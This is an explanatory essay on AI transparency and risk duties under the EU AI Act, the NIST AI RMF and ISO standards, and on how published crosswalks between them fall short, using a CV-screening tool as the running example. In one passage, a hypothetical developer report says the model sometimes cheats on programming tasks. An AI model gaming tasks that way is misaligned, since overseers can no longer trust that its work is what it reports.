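The AI Act's Recital 27, by contrast, includes explainability in its description of transparency. NIST's framework covers risks related to transparency and accountability in Measure 2.8, and explanations of the model and its output in Measure 2.9. The software company could therefore send its American customer a complete file under Measure 2.8 without explaining any scores. A European customer who wants evidence of transparency should ask for the information covered by both measures.

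### The AI Act's separate duties

Recital 27 of the AI Act draws on the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. It describes transparency as developing and using AI systems so that they are traceable and explainable, people know when they are dealing with AI, deployers are informed of a system's capabilities and limitations, and affected people are informed of their rights. The binding duties are in several articles, each with its own audience.

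| Provision | Who informs whom | What they learn | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider of a high-risk system informs the deployer | How to interpret and use the system, and its limits | With the system |
| Article 26 | Deployer informs people about whom it makes decisions | That it uses a high-risk system | No exact moment in the Act |
| Article 50 | Provider or deployer informs people who encounter AI or its output | That they are dealing with AI, or that AI made the content | By the first contact |
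| Article 53 | Developer of a general-purpose model informs authorities | Detailed technical documentation | On request |
| Article 53 | The same developer informs companies that build on the model | Capabilities, limitations and technical requirements | When they integrate the model |
| Article 53 | The same developer informs the public | A summary of the training content and, in practice, little else | When it releases the model |
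| Article 86 | Deployer informs a person affected by a decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request, after the decision |

**Instructions for the employer.** Article 13 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply concise, complete, correct and clear instructions. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and robustness, foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, and the human oversight measures. For the CV tool, they should include its 79% accuracy on two-column CVs as well as its 90% accuracy on plain ones.

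The provider has to describe performance for specific groups of people only "when appropriate", and the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". The provider of a hiring tool would struggle to argue that group results are inappropriate. The second qualification is more of a problem, because a provider whose tool cannot explain its scores may have nothing to describe.

**Notices about AI.** Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Chatbots must tell people that they are talking to AI, and deepfakes need a label. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect. The grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December. By August, more than 180 organisations had signed a code of practice on these rules, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and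 transparency requirements* (2026). This code is separate from the one for general-purpose models.

The exceptions are fairly broad. A chatbot needs no notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person that they are talking to AI. Output needs no marking when the system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially change what the user supplied. Artists and satirists can disclose a deepfake in a way that does not spoil the work. A publisher must label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Certain law enforcement uses are also exempt.

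Article 50 probably has little effect on the ranking, because applicants upload a file and never converse with the tool. If the employer adds a chatbot to schedule interviews, though, applicants must be told that the chatbot is AI. An applicant who sees that notice only in the scheduling window might reasonably assume that a person read their CV. Article 26 will close this gap by requiring employers to tell applicants when a high-risk system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. But that duty, like Article 13, will not apply to hiring tools until December 2027.

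Some AI practices are unlawful even when people are told about them. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists emotion recognition in workplaces among the practices the Act prohibits. An employer could not avoid the ban by telling applicants that software would analyse their facial expressions.

**Documentation of the model.** Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to prepare one set of documents for authorities and a smaller one for companies that build on the model, which the Act calls downstream providers. Annex XI lists the contents of the first set, and Annex XII those of the second. Punzi and colleagues point out that Annex XI includes everything in Annex XII, along with further items.

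Under Annex XI, authorities can learn, if they ask, how the developer selected its training data and which methods it used to detect biases in the data. Under Annex XII, the software company is entitled to know the type and origin of the data and how the developer curated it, but not the methods for detecting bias. The company is therefore entitled to less information about bias in the model than authorities are, even though it has to examine its hiring tool for discrimination.

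The Transparency chapter of the EU's Code of Practice lists these items in a Model Documentation Form, which shows who is entitled to each one. A developer that signs the chapter also commits to answering downstream providers' requests for further information they need, normally within 14 days. Punzi and colleagues conclude that the form largely follows the two annexes and so does not close the gap. They accept that protecting trade secrets can be proportionate, but note that this protection reduces the evidence available to the company legally responsible for the finished system.

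Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to prepare either set of documents, unless the model carries systemic risk. A company with a copy of the model can run many of the tests itself, which partly makes up for the missing documents.

The best place to ask for more information about a closed model is the written agreement between the two companies. The Act provides for voluntary model terms for such agreements, but Punzi and colleagues report that the AI Office has not published any. A small company will find it hard to negotiate with a developer that has thousands of customers. The AI Office, which has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August, runs a channel where downstream providers can complain about alleged breaches of the Act. A complaint has a good chance if the developer withholds something that Annex XII lists,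 but a developer that refuses to share its bias tests has not necessarily broken any rule.

The European Commission cites unexplained hiring decisions as one reason for the AI Act. Under Article 86, a person can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected job application should normally qualify. Because the right depends on the system being classified as high-risk, applicants probably cannot rely on it before December 2027.

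Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. Data protection law provides a similar right for decisions made solely by automated means. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a credit check, the EU Court of Justice held that a person is entitled to learn which procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. If a recruiter makes the final decision after looking at the ranking, data protection law may not help the applicant, and Article 86 becomes more important.

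### A detailed report that answers neither question

Suppose the developer of the model inside the CV tool publishes a 250-page report on the model. In it, the developer gives results for hundreds of benchmarks, describes how the model responds to questions about biological weapons and admits that the model sometimes cheats on programming tasks. By most standards, the developer is very transparent.

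The employer has one interview left to offer and two candidates, whom the tool scored 71 and 68. Language models often give slightly different answers to the same question, so the employer needs to know how much a score varies when the tool rereads the same CV. If the standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, is 4 points, the 3-point difference is little reason to prefer one candidate, and the recruiter should read both CVs.

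This figure depends on how the software company instructs the model and converts its answers into scores, so the developer's report cannot contain it. The software company has to measure it and put it in the instructions for use. Without it, a recruiter would naturally treat a score of 71 as better than a score of 68.

A rejected applicant asks the employer for an explanation. She scored 61, and the employer interviewed everyone who scored at least 70. One way to find out what lowered her score is an ablation test, in which the tester changes one item in the CV and scores it again. Punzi and colleagues list reports of such tests among the evidence a provider could keep. The method works with a closed model because the tester needs only the model's output.

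To reduce the effect of random variation, the company scores each version 20 times and averages the scores. With a standard deviation of 4 points, each average has a standard error of about 0.9 points (4 ÷ √20).

| Version of the applicant's CV | Average score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| As she submitted it | 61 | – |
| Without her master's degree | 58 | −3 |
| With experience of the program in the advert | 64 | +3 |
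| With continuous employment in place of a two-year career break | 72 | +11 |

The career break lowered her score by about 11 points, enough to lose her the interview. If the recruiter had asked the model for an explanation, the answer might have cited her missing experience with the program, which accounts for only 3 points. Even the test is approximate, because changing two items at once may have a different effect from the sum of the separate changes.

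The explanation is also evidence of possible discrimination against women, which an employer might prefer not to know about. That is a good reason for the software company to run the test on a large sample of CVs before it sells the tool, and for the employer to insist on seeing the results.

It is unclear how much of this Article 86 requires. An employer could say that the tool ranked the applicant below the cut-off because they matched the advert poorly, and claim that this states the main elements of the decision. Courts have not yet decided whether that is enough. Either way, the employer must give the explanation, but it did not build the tool and cannot run the test unless the company that did provides a way.

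The developer's documents play only a small part in the toolkit by Punzi and colleagues. The toolkit breaks Articles 9 to 15 and an annex on technical documentation into 94 checklist items with 488 questions. In a sample of seven questions about scoring, the researchers suggest the developer's model card, a summary of a model's properties and limits, as evidence for two. The software company has to supply most of the other evidence, such as records of which outputs it monitors and what it does when the developer updates the model.

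### System cards and risk reports

Developers of the most capable models also use "transparency" to mean disclosing dangerous capabilities. A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing the tests it ran, the weaknesses it found and the safeguards it added. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, which cover its models and its internal research. The main readers of these documents are researchers, journalists and officials. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but developers still decide much of what they disclose about their tests.

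Outsiders sometimes contribute to these documents. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed how well the model could do AI research. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few tests of its own. METR wrote the summary for the system card, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR received no payment and disclosed all these conditions, so readers can judge its independence.

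The December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 AI developers on how much they disclose, with one point for each of 100 items of information. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may come from changes to the indicators and the companies scored, so it does not prove that developers became more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generator company Midjourney each scored 14.

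The index measures what companies disclose about their models, including training data, computing power and effects on society. It is useful for comparing developers. But a company that scores 95 could still have its model used in a hiring tool that nobody can explain to an applicant.

A high score would not show whether the most important evidence is public either. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* praises the company's August 2026 report for revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose, provided that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst of it. METR could judge this better because it had read a private version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, although those models may already have crossed the threshold for automated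 research.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR wrote that review as part of a larger investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR access to measurements from several stages of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

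Readers of the public version have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR was free to state those conclusions, to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and to say whether a finding depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

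This arrangement at least shows readers where the gaps are. The gaps in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report were harder to judge. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on, but the risk report relied substantially on evidence that the public could not see, including internal tests and a staff survey, and only summarized the results. A reader who looked for redactions would have underestimated how much was missing.

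The evidence missing from the November assessment matters more because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Other experts can't check whether they would have drawn different conclusions from the same data.

Anthropic wanted to keep such evidence from other developers, and there is a serious safety argument for doing so. If the evidence reveals which methods make research faster, publishing it could spread the acceleration that METR was investigating, including to companies with weaker safeguards, and publication could not be undone. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report.

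The same secrecy also protects Anthropic's business, and outsiders cannot tell which reason explains a particular redaction. Pip White, Anthropic's head in the UK and Ireland, gave both reasons in a letter to the House of Commons committee on business and science on 4 December. White (2026) declined to give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

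The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day. Byrne (2026) recognised the case for not publishing sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. His argument seems right, since competitors would learn nothing from a document that stayed confidential. But each additional reader makes a leak more likely, so the committee would need to show that it can protect the material. Mowshowitz thinks the US Congress should also ask for the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

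Article 53 of the AI Act already applies a similar principle. It gives authorities more information than it gives the public, and the Act binds those authorities to confidentiality. But the required documentation describes general-purpose models that a developer places on the EU market. METR's most sensitive evidence concerned unreleased models and the pace of a company's research, so the AI Office might not receive it under Article 53 either.

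## What the published crosswalks compare and what they have achieved

Comparing two documents clause by clause is slow, so companies often start from a crosswalk, a table that matches the terms or requirements of one document with those of another. Suppose the software company has assembled evidence under the NIST AI RMF for its American customer and now wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A crosswalk could help it find the evidence an auditor will ask about. Few published crosswalks also show where the two documents differ, though ideally they would.

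NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page lists a dozen crosswalks to the AI RMF, three of them credited to NIST itself. The others come from Microsoft, the software trade group BSA, the US standards committee INCITS, the University of California, Berkeley, and organisations in Japan, Korea and Singapore. NIST requires a listed crosswalk to reflect the AI RMF accurately, but its rules do not mention accuracy about the other document. The rules also require the other document to be available for free, although ISO sells the standards that several of the crosswalks cover.

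In June 2026, the newest entry on the list dated from August 2025. The only listed crosswalk that covered the AI Act still used the proposed Act rather than the enacted law.

### The January 2023 table of words

NIST published its *Crosswalk* on the same day as the AI RMF, and it is still labeled "Draft for Comment". The *Crosswalk* compares NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI with terms from four other documents, including the proposed AI Act and the OECD's AI recommendation.

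| NIST AI RMF | OECD recommendation | Proposed AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable (includes accuracy and robustness) | Robustness | Robustness, validation, accuracy |
| Safe | Safe, safety | Safety |
| Accountable and transparent | Transparency, responsible disclosure, accountability | Transparency, accountability |

The table matches words with words. It has no column for differences and gives no definitions, apart from a few quoted phrases.

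The first row pairs the OECD's "robustness" with NIST's "valid and reliable", a heading that includes robustness among other things. The software company could report its 90% accuracy on clean CVs under that heading without ever testing an unusual layout. A reader who relied on the table might take that result as evidence of robustness.

The row for safety is probably the most misleading because it appears to show perfect agreement. European officials sometimes use "safety" far more broadly than NIST does, to mean everything the Act requires of a high-risk system, including non-discrimination. The table lists non-discrimination under fairness, so a reader who looked up only "safety" would not find it.

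### Clauses matched with clauses

Microsoft's crosswalk, which NIST hosts, is much more detailed. For each outcome in the AI RMF, it lists related clauses from the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. Numbers in the crosswalk that begin with B refer to the standard's guidance on its controls.

| NIST outcome | ISO/IEC 42001 clauses that Microsoft lists | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 2.2: staff and partners receive training in AI risk management | 7.2 Competence | Close |
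| Measure 2.6: the system is demonstrably safe and can fail safely | Event logs, monitoring, verification and validation, risk assessment | Loose |
| Measure 2.7: the organisation evaluates security and resilience | Development data, roles and responsibilities, alignment with other policies, and four others | Very loose |
| Measure 2.8: the organisation examines risks to transparency and accountability | Development data, impact on individuals and society, objectives for development and use, risk assessment | Loose |

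The two documents match closely on training because, under both, the people who handle AI risks should be competent to do so. But NIST's outcome explicitly includes partners, so a training record that covers only employees might not satisfy it.

For safety, the ISO/IEC clauses describe activities: logging, monitoring, testing and risk assessment. NIST also asks for a result, namely tolerable remaining risk and a system that fails safely. A CV-screening tool that silently ranks unreadable files last could have complete logs and a finished risk assessment without achieving that result.

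The row on security is hard to defend because a company could document everyone's responsibilities and align its AI policy with its other policies without testing whether hidden text changes the ranking. Microsoft lists the clause on verification and validation under safety but not under security.

The transparency row, Measure 2.8, has a more practical fault. It cites none of the B.8 clauses in ISO/IEC 42001, which cover information for users and other interested parties. Microsoft instead cites the clause on information for users in the rows for reliability and explanation, so someone searching for evidence of transparency would miss the most relevant part of the standard.

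The table also gives some clauses two different titles. Clause B.3.2 is "AI roles and responsibilities" in one row and "Management review inputs" in another, and B.2.2 appears as both "AI policy" and "Customers". These errors are easy to correct, but they suggest that nobody checked the table closely against the standard.

INCITS wrote the crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk management, and NIST lists a revised version dated August 2025. The crosswalk has only four rows, one for each of NIST's main headings. It reasonably matches the ISO/IEC clauses on assessing likelihood and consequences with both "map" and "measure", but it doesn't mention that the two documents define risk differently. The software company could follow the matched clauses and still count only the consequences for itself, not those for the rejected applicants.

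INCITS does record one difference, noting that the ISO/IEC clause on communication and consultation has no match in the AI RMF. That is debatable, because NIST's Govern 5 category covers engaging people who work with AI or are affected by it. Still, readers can at least see the judgement and disagree with it.

The crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42005, the guidance on impact assessment, has more gaps. In NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology*, INCITS compares a draft of the standard with NIST's 19 categories and leaves eight of them blank. All four categories under "manage" are blank, presumably because an impact assessment describes effects and does not decide what to do about them. The two other categories that deal with third-party software and data are also blank.

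Those blanks suggest that an impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42005 will do little to show an American customer how the software company manages its tool's dependence on another company's model. INCITS doesn't explain the blanks, though, so a reader cannot tell whether the standard omits a subject or covers it too thinly to count.

### Singapore's AI Verify

AI Verify is a testing framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Companies that use it answer questions about their procedures and can run technical tests. The *AI Verify Testing Framework* has 11 principles, with separate headings for transparency, safety, security and robustness.

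NIST (2023) matched its 19 categories with items in AI Verify. Some rows are so broad that they exclude almost nothing. For example, Measure 2, which covers the evaluation of every trustworthy characteristic, has matches under 11 AI Verify headings. The strangest row pairs Govern 3, on workforce diversity, with items that include "Robustness 6.1". Hiring a diverse team does not test a system's robustness, although such a team may well notice inputs worth testing, such as the two-column CVs common in some countries.

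IMDA's later crosswalk, NIST (2025), covers NIST's profile for generative AI, a companion to the AI RMF with more than 200 suggested actions. It matches them one by one, which makes it possible to see how each word fares:

- **Robustness.** NIST has six actions under Measure 2.5, on whether a system is valid and reliable. IMDA matches five of them with its robustness items.
- **Safety.** Of the seven actions under Measure 2.6, IMDA matches four with safety alone, two with security alone and one with both.
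- **Transparency.** None of the four actions under Measure 2.8, on transparency and accountability, has a match under AI Verify's transparency heading. IMDA places them under accountability, safety and data governance.

The two frameworks still overlap on transparency, since IMDA matches seven actions from other parts of NIST's profile with its transparency items. But a company that sent a Singaporean customer its Measure 2.8 file labelled "transparency" would be sending evidence that IMDA mostly classifies as something else. Someone reading the table would notice this only by looking up the item numbers.

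Those numbers also change. The 2023 crosswalk refers to a twelfth group, "Organisational Considerations", which is not among the 11 current principles. TTA (2024), a Korean standards association, went through all 72 of NIST's subcategories to match them with its own guidebook, and that mapping will also need updating when NIST revises the AI RMF.

### The EU-US attempt to agree on the words

The European Union and the United States tried the more ambitious approach of writing shared definitions through the Trade and Technology Council (TTC), a forum for officials from both sides. The council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022) listed risk, harm, robustness and safety among the terms to define, but not transparency. The officials also planned a shared collection of metrics and a tracker of AI risks.

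The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council published the first edition of its glossary, the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2023 with 65 terms. For most terms, the experts set a European definition beside an American one and then wrote or chose a final version. Readers can therefore see what each side gave up, which makes the glossary more informative than NIST's tables.

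| Term | European definition | American definition | Final definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Technical robustness, plus robustness "from a social perspective" | Maintaining performance under a variety of circumstances | Both combined |
| Safety | Reducing the risk of accidents from machine learning | No danger to life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions | The American one |
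| Transparency | No entry | No entry | No entry, only "opacity" |

For robustness, the experts added the two definitions together. The social half concerns whether the system takes account of the context in which it operates. A CV tool that handled every layout perfectly might still lack social robustness if employers predictably rejected everyone in the bottom half of its ranking without reading their CVs. That goes well beyond NIST's wording, and it is doubtful whether Article 15 of the AI Act covers such a case. Each side could accept the combined definition because it contained their own, but a supplier can meet one half and ignore the other.

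The "European" definition of safety came from a 2016 text by Dario Amodei and other researchers. It covered unintended harmful behaviour, so it left out deliberate misuse, which later became a main subject of AI developers' safety frameworks. The experts preferred the ISO/IEC wording that NIST uses. Neither definition mentions fundamental rights.

The glossary covers transparency only by defining opacity. A system is opaque if its processes, functions, output or behaviour are "unavailable or incomprehensible to all stakeholders". Taken literally, this means a system is not opaque if even one stakeholder understands it. The CV tool would not count as opaque if the software company's engineers understood it, even if applicants knew nothing about it. The experts may have meant that a system is opaque if any stakeholder cannot access or understand these aspects of it, but the text does not make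 this clear.

Their European source distinguished how a system works as a whole, how its programmers wrote the code, and how the program ran in a particular case. A rejected applicant who wants to know why she scored 61 is asking about the third. The final definition dropped these distinctions and is less precise as a result.

The experts also set aside 41 terms that legislators or other institutions were still defining, including "risk" and "harm", even though the roadmap had listed both. This was sensible at the time, because the glossary might otherwise have contradicted the coming AI Act, but it left out two terms that definitions of safety depend on.

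The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council invited comments on the first edition of its *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* for four weeks in late 2023 and received 34 contributions. The second edition, published in April 2024, added 13 terms and amended 24. The experts added the origin of datasets to the things that can be opaque. They left the entries for robustness and safety unchanged and still included none for transparency.

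The experts also didn't add definitions of risk or harm. By then the European Parliament had approved the text of the AI Act, and the experts took their definitions of "deep fake" and "training data" from it. They didn't explain why they left out the Act's definition of risk, but adopting it would have meant choosing between the Act's wording and NIST's.

The experts took the absence of comments on 24 of the 65 original terms as evidence of an emerging consensus. This evidence is weak because there were only 34 contributions, and many readers may have had nothing to say about "scalability" or "transfer learning".

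The April 2024 meeting was the council's last before the US administration changed in January 2025, and no third edition of the glossary appears to have followed. The AI Act does not refer to the glossary, so the glossary's definitions are not binding. The glossary's clearest success is with a different term, "AI system". The second edition adopts the OECD's definition, which closely resembles the one in the Act.

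### Dhiman's layers and domains

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) tries to bring the AI Act, the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 into one structure. Vinod Dhiman, a technical program manager in Virginia, first argues that crosswalks matching individual controls are incomplete and sometimes misleading because they suggest that the documents can substitute for one another. He names three differences between the documents that no table can remove: their legal force, what they govern, and their criteria for what counts as risky.

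His answer is to compare the documents on five layers:

- what each document is meant to protect or promote
- what it governs, such as a system or an organisation
- how it identifies risk
- which controls it requires
- what evidence it produces

The risk layer is the most useful for the CV tool. The tool is high-risk by law, but its remaining risk might be modest when measured under NIST's framework. A simple crosswalk can't record this disagreement, but Dhiman would have the company record both results and keep the legal classification even if the measured risk is low.

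Separately from the layers, he sorts the requirements into eight domains that should stay stable when laws change. They include data governance, human oversight, and monitoring after sale. The domain that matters most here is "robustness, accuracy and security":

| AI Act | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | Safe, secure and resilient, valid and reliable | "Annex A lifecycle and security controls" |

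This row has the faults that Dhiman warns about. It pairs a product requirement with controls on an organisation's procedures without noting the difference, and it identifies no specific ISO/IEC control. It also pairs NIST's "safe" with Article 15, although the Act deals with remaining risks to health and safety mainly in Article 9, which Dhiman assigns to another domain.

If the software company filed only the CV tool's accuracy on clean CVs under this domain, it would have some evidence for all three columns. Nothing in the row indicates that the company should also report the much lower results for two-column CVs and for attacks.

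Dhiman's own example shows how easily detail gets lost. For a system that helps radiologists decide which scans to read first, he treats clinical validation, robustness tests and security work as one set of evidence and matches it with Article 15 and with NIST's "safe" and "secure and resilient". He leaves out "valid and reliable", where NIST places both accuracy and robustness.

The other rows have gaps too. His transparency domain covers technical documents, logs, information for deployers and notices about AI. It does not list the employer's duty to tell applicants that it uses the tool, or the right to an explanation. The NIST column of his table omits fairness, the characteristic that matters most for a hiring tool, although he discusses discrimination elsewhere in the paper.

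Dhiman intends the domains as headings, and he wants every control beneath them to keep links to its exact sources. He has also published a machine-readable version that can hold more detail than a table. He acknowledges that the structure cannot turn an ISO/IEC certificate into compliance with the Act, and that nobody has yet tested it on a portfolio of real systems. The eight domains seem workable as folders for storing evidence. The layers are better for comparing meanings, but Dhiman does not apply them to the individual rows, where they would be most useful.

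### Merging 154 requirements into 12

Dhiman discusses a closely related crosswalk, *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026), by researchers in the United Arab Emirates and the United States. It covers the same three documents but applies them to transport systems, such as junctions with AI-controlled signals. It divides the documents into 154 requirements (55 from ISO/IEC 42001, 37 from the AI Act and 62 from NIST) and merges them into 12 controls.

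Their method is more explicit than any of the crosswalks on NIST's list. They put each pair of requirements through three tests:

1. Do both require the same action on the same thing, such as a dataset or a risk register? If not, they stay separate.
2. Would one document satisfy an assessor who asked about either requirement? If not, the two can share a control but need separate evidence.
3. Does meeting one requirement always mean meeting the other? If so, the stricter one sets the control. If neither includes the other, the control has to contain both.

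Suppose one rule required the CV tool to handle ten layouts and another required it to handle any three of those ten. A tool that met the first rule would always meet the second, so a merged control would need only the ten-layout rule. If one rule covered layouts and the other covered hidden text, meeting either wouldn't guarantee meeting the other, so the merged control would have to keep both.

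The method is sound, but the results are less reliable. For example, Control 10, "Robustness & Security", combines Article 15(4) and 15(5) of the AI Act with several NIST outcomes and with "A.10" of ISO/IEC 42001, but A.10 covers suppliers and customers. The natural match is A.6.2.4, which covers verifying and validating a system.

Butt and colleagues also cite A.13 and A.14 for transparency, A.15 for human oversight, and A.16 to A.18 for incidents and suppliers. None of these controls exists, because the standard's controls end at A.10.

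The researchers report that their software checked every link between requirements, controls and documents and found none broken. They acknowledge that this confirms only that their catalogue is internally consistent. The software could not detect a wrong clause number, because it did not compare the catalogue with the standard. They also write that all 154 requirements lead to at least one control, but the percentages they report imply that only 141 do.

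### Whether crosswalks save work

Supporters of crosswalks often promise savings. When Singapore and the United States published their first crosswalk, ZDNET's *Singapore and US sync up on AI governance* reported that it was meant to reduce the cost of meeting several sets of requirements. The crosswalk contains no estimate of that cost, either before or after its introduction.

Butt and colleagues report that their scheme would reduce the number of documents by 45.9%. They list 37 documents that a company might write if it handled the three regimes separately, and 20 that would serve all three under their scheme. The reduction depends heavily on the list, which they drew up themselves. They calculate that it would be 39.4% with 33 separate documents and 51.2% with 41. They tested the scheme on four invented transport systems.

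Fewer documents also don't necessarily mean less work. If the software company merged two 30-page test reports into one 55-page report, it would halve the number of documents but save only five pages. To measure the crosswalk's effect, a study would need to record the hours that comparable companies spent with and without it, and how many requirements each group missed. Dhiman proposes a similar study as future work.

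The degree of merging is also a poor measure of success. Butt and colleagues calculate it as one minus the number of controls divided by the number of requirements, which gives 92% for 12 controls. Merging all the requirements into a single control, such as "manage AI responsibly", would score 99.4%. They also tested a version with eight controls and reported that none of their structural measures separated it from the 12-control version, even though it blurred useful distinctions.

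### Whether mappers agree with each other

A crosswalk is a series of judgements, so it matters whether a second expert would make the same ones. Butt and colleagues have not yet tested this. They plan to have two practitioners independently classify 30 requirements and to measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts agreement by luck:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

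If the two practitioners agreed on 24 of the 30 requirements (80%), and chance alone would produce agreement on 12 (40%), kappa would be 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67, just below the researchers' target of 0.70. They say they would have to revise the crosswalk if practitioners could not apply it consistently.

The nearest existing evidence comes from PASTA, a tool cited by Butt and colleagues. It uses language models to judge AI systems against five policies. In a study with 12 participants, its ratings correlated fairly well with those of experts (at least 0.626, where 1 is perfect). That shows some agreement about whether a system meets a policy, but not about whether two policies require the same thing.

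The crosswalks published by Microsoft and by Butt and colleagues partly overlap, because both match NIST's outcomes with ISO/IEC 42001. The table below compares them on risk, bias and the outcomes closest to robustness, safety and transparency. Control A.6.2.4 and guidance B.6.2.4 concern the same subject, so the A and B numbers are comparable.

| NIST outcome | Microsoft | Butt and colleagues | In common |
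|---|---|---|---|
| Map 5.1, likelihood and size of impacts | 6.1.2, B.5.2 | 6.1, A.4.1–A.4.3 | Clause 6.1 |
| Measure 2.5, valid and reliable | B.6.2.4, B.6.2.5, B.6.2.7, B.8.2 | A.9 | Nothing |
| Measure 2.6, safety | 8.2, B.6.2.4, B.6.2.6, B.6.2.8 | A.7.1–A.7.3, A.10 | Nothing |
| Measure 2.7, security and resilience | B.2.3, B.3.2, B.5.2, B.6.1.2, B.6.2.3, B.7.2, B.9.3 | A.10 | Nothing |
| Measure 2.8, transparency and accountability | 6.1.2, B.5.4, B.5.5, B.6.1.2, B.7.2, B.9.3 | Not in their catalogue | Nothing |
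| Measure 2.11, fairness and bias | B.5.4, B.5.5 | A.7.4 | Nothing |

Six rows are far too few to measure agreement, and wrong clause numbers in the second crosswalk explain some of the mismatch. The two teams also had different aims, since Butt and colleagues were grouping requirements rather than matching them in pairs. Even so, a company using both tables to find its robustness evidence would read completely different parts of the same standard. The teams agree only on risk assessment, where both documents use similar language.

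### Proof or navigation

No provision of the AI Act lets a provider use a crosswalk to prove compliance. EN 18286 has annexes that match its clauses with the Act's articles, but even these have legal effect only if the Official Journal cites the standard. The European Commission has declined to use ISO/IEC 42001 for the Act's quality management requirements.

Defenders of crosswalks can reply that a crosswalk is a free index that tells a compliance officer who knows one document where to start reading in another. NIST states that listing a crosswalk doesn't imply that either document covers everything in the other, and the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council likewise disclaimed any aim of complete harmonisation. On this view, a loose match wastes only half an hour of the officer's time. Without the table, she might never have realised that the company's existing layout tests were relevant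 to the ISO/IEC clause on verification and validation, and might have paid for them again.

This argument is good and holds for several of the tables. Microsoft's row on reliability, for example, does lead from NIST's Measure 2.5 to that clause. An index can still be useful with many loose matches, as long as it doesn't omit the important ones.

But some promoters of crosswalks have claimed more. Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* describes the 2023 table as a guide to how adopting one framework can help a company meet the criteria of the other. The AI Verify Foundation, which promotes Singapore's framework, went further and announced that companies could use AI Verify to achieve the desired outcomes of both frameworks. A table that matches workforce diversity with robustness cannot support that claim. Customers who hear it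 may reasonably think that one set of tests is enough.

The tables also have to work as indexes, and for that purpose omissions are more serious than loose matches. A compliance officer who follows a loose match will soon notice that the clause is about something else, but nothing in the table shows her that a clause is missing. Microsoft's transparency row, for example, leaves out the clauses on informing users and other interested parties. Until someone corrects the row, she would do better to start with the contents page of ISO/IEC 42001, which lists those clauses under their own heading.

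## How to build a comparison that exposes gaps

It is safer to begin a comparison by listing every requirement and then look for evidence that might meet each one. Companies often begin with the evidence they already have and look for requirements that resemble it. A requirement that resembles none of the evidence then never gets a row in the table, so the comparison misses the largest gaps.

The steps are:

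1. Write down who will use the comparison and what they will decide with it.
2. List the requirements from the current text, and split each one until it contains a single duty for a single party.
3. Beside each requirement, list any evidence that might meet it.
4. Ask the five questions below about each pair.
5. Record how the evidence relates to the requirement, and why.
6. Check the table in the opposite direction, and have a second person review a sample.

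Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) explain NIST's method for such comparisons in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST IR 8477). They wrote it for cybersecurity and privacy documents but expect it to work for other subjects. They warn that people often map one document to another without recording why, so readers have to guess what a match means. One sentence stating the reason is enough to prevent this. The software company could write, "Our compliance officer needs to know which AI Act requirements for the CV tool our existing evidence meets, and what is missing."

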